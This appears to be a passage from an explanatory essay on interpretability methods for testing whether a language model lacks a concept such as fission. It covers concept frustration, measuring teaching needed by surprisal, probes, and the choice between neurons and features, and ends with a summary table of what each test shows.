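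In general, take two known concepts, 1 and 2, and a hidden one, 3. Let s₁₂ be the similarity between the first two, which is positive if they tend to go together and negative if they oppose each other, and define s₁₃ and s₂₃ in the same way. The three concepts are frustrated if

sign(s₁₂) ≠ sign(s₁₃ × s₂₃)

The two distances oppose each other, so s₁₂ is negative. Depth opposes both distances, so s₁₃ and s₂₃ are also negative, and their product is positive. The sign of s₁₂ therefore differs from the sign of s₁₃ × s₂₃. The size of s₁₃ × s₂₃ measures how strong the frustration is.

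A fission bomb would fit this pattern. Ordinary bombs generally have to be heavier to do more damage. Fission greatly increases the damage while reducing the weight, so its relations to the two have opposite signs.

Parisini and colleagues looked for hidden concepts by comparing directions for known concepts with directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in a model's activity. They gave more weight to directions that affected the model's task. In 50 simulations of the flat and round Earths, frustration was higher on the round Earth by this measure (p = 0.005), but ordinary angles between the directions did not clearly separate the two.

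They also tried two real tasks. One was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, using the concepts of positive sentiment, negative sentiment and intensity. The other was telling gulls from terns in photographs, using white upper parts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, frustration between the first two concepts was higher when the researchers left out the third than when they included it.

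These results are modest. Both p-values were 0.0488, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and came from ten overlapping splits of the same data. The researchers also chose concepts they already knew to be frustrated. Frustration is also not a true contradiction. Three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart are frustrated because they all point partly against one another, but the arrangement is possible. And a missing concept causes no frustration if it is unrelated to the known ones or fits in with them.

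More importantly, the method compares a list of concepts that people have chosen with what a model has learned, so it can find gaps in the list but not in the model. To find what the 1930 model lacks, one would need to treat its concepts as the incomplete list and take the hidden directions from a modern model. That would require a mapping between the two models, so the translation problem would return.

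### Teaching the concept

The remaining approach is to teach the 1930 model about fission, either by explaining it in a prompt or by training the model further on examples, and measure how much teaching it needs.

We can measure how much teaching a model needs by showing it cases one at a time, asking it to predict each label before we reveal it, and adding up its surprisal at the correct labels. Suppose there are 20 cases, half of which involve fission. A model that always guesses has a surprisal of 1 bit per case, or 20 bits in total. A model that guesses on the first four cases and then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 has a total surprisal of 4 + 16 × 0.15, or about 6.4 bits. This total comes close to measuring what Rule and Piantadosi call R(c), the information about a concept that a learner still has to get from outside.

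The amount of training needed to teach a model fission means little without a comparison. One could also teach the model an arbitrary way of sorting the same cases, or teach fission to a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that such comparisons can be informative. When they cut the probe's training data from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 or 400, the gap between its accuracy on parts of speech and its accuracy on random categories widened, which suggests that the real categories take fewer examples to learn.

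But needing little teaching would not show that the model already had the concept. The lessons may have supplied it, or the model may have assembled it from familiar parts only during the lessons, as the dancer did with her eight moves. The model might also learn a shortcut, such as labelling a case "fission" whenever the survivors fall ill, which would also cover cases involving radium. Ruling this out would require testing the model on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

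Explaining fission in the prompt is still the most direct test of whether it is inexpressible in the strongest sense, meaning that the model could not represent it even with an explanation. Further training changes the weights, so it can show that a network of this design can represent fission, but not that the original model could.

A model may fail to learn a concept only because the teaching method was poor. When researchers taught Gemma to give answers that another model would find more probable, five examples in a prompt worked much less well than training a new word. Someone who had tried only the prompt might have concluded that the model could not represent the concept.

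### Neurons, features and claims of absence

Any claim that a model lacks a concept also depends on whether researchers search its neurons or its features. A neuron is a single unit in a network, and the network's design fixes how many there are. Features are patterns that researchers extract afterwards with an autoencoder, and their number depends on the autoencoder. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's approach at the time as identifying features and then working out how they interact. The usual reason for preferring features to neurons was that a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

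Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged this preference in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that researchers can trace a model's behaviour to a similarly small number of units whether they use autoencoder features or the neurons in the model's small internal networks.

If neurons are the right units, one could in principle search completely for a fission unit by examining every neuron. If the right units are learned features, the search is limited by the quality of the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features and features that differ between training runs among the known problems. A concept missing from one autoencoder might therefore appear in another trained on the same model.

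Resolving this dispute would not show whether a model can express a state. Even a complete search of the neurons could show only that no single neuron stands for fission, which is the weakest sense of "inexpressible". The model might still represent fission by combining units for atoms, splitting and bombs. With only 1,000 units there are about 166 million possible groups of three, and the model may form the right group only when a question requires it. Nobody can check all the combinations one by one. A claim that none of them represents fission therefore has to rest on several kinds of test all failing to find one, using methods that do find comparable concepts.

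The table shows what each test could establish about the 1930 model and fission.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with control tasks | The activity contains information that separates fission from the alternatives tested | This probe found nothing at this layer with these examples |
| Removing or transplanting activity | The model uses that information for the predictions tested | The model may not use it, may have another copy, or the edit may have been poor |
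| Truth probe | The activity separates sentences about fission by truth, or by something that usually goes with truth | The probe may not work on this kind of sentence |
| Compression and distinction tests | The model's expectations follow the differences between fission and the other causes tested | The model treats these cases inconsistently, though it may still encode the difference |
| Inductive bias probe | The model generalises from new examples by using the distinction | The model does not readily use the distinction to learn this task |
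| Concept frustration | A list of known concepts probably leaves out something that matters for the task | Nothing important may be missing, or the missing concept may fit in with the known ones |
| Explanation in a prompt | The model can use the concept once it has help | The explanation may have been inadequate, or the concept may be beyond the model |
| Further training | A network of this design can learn the concept | The training may have been too short or unsuitable |
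| Search of neurons or features | A single unit responds to fission | No unit on that list does, though a combination might |
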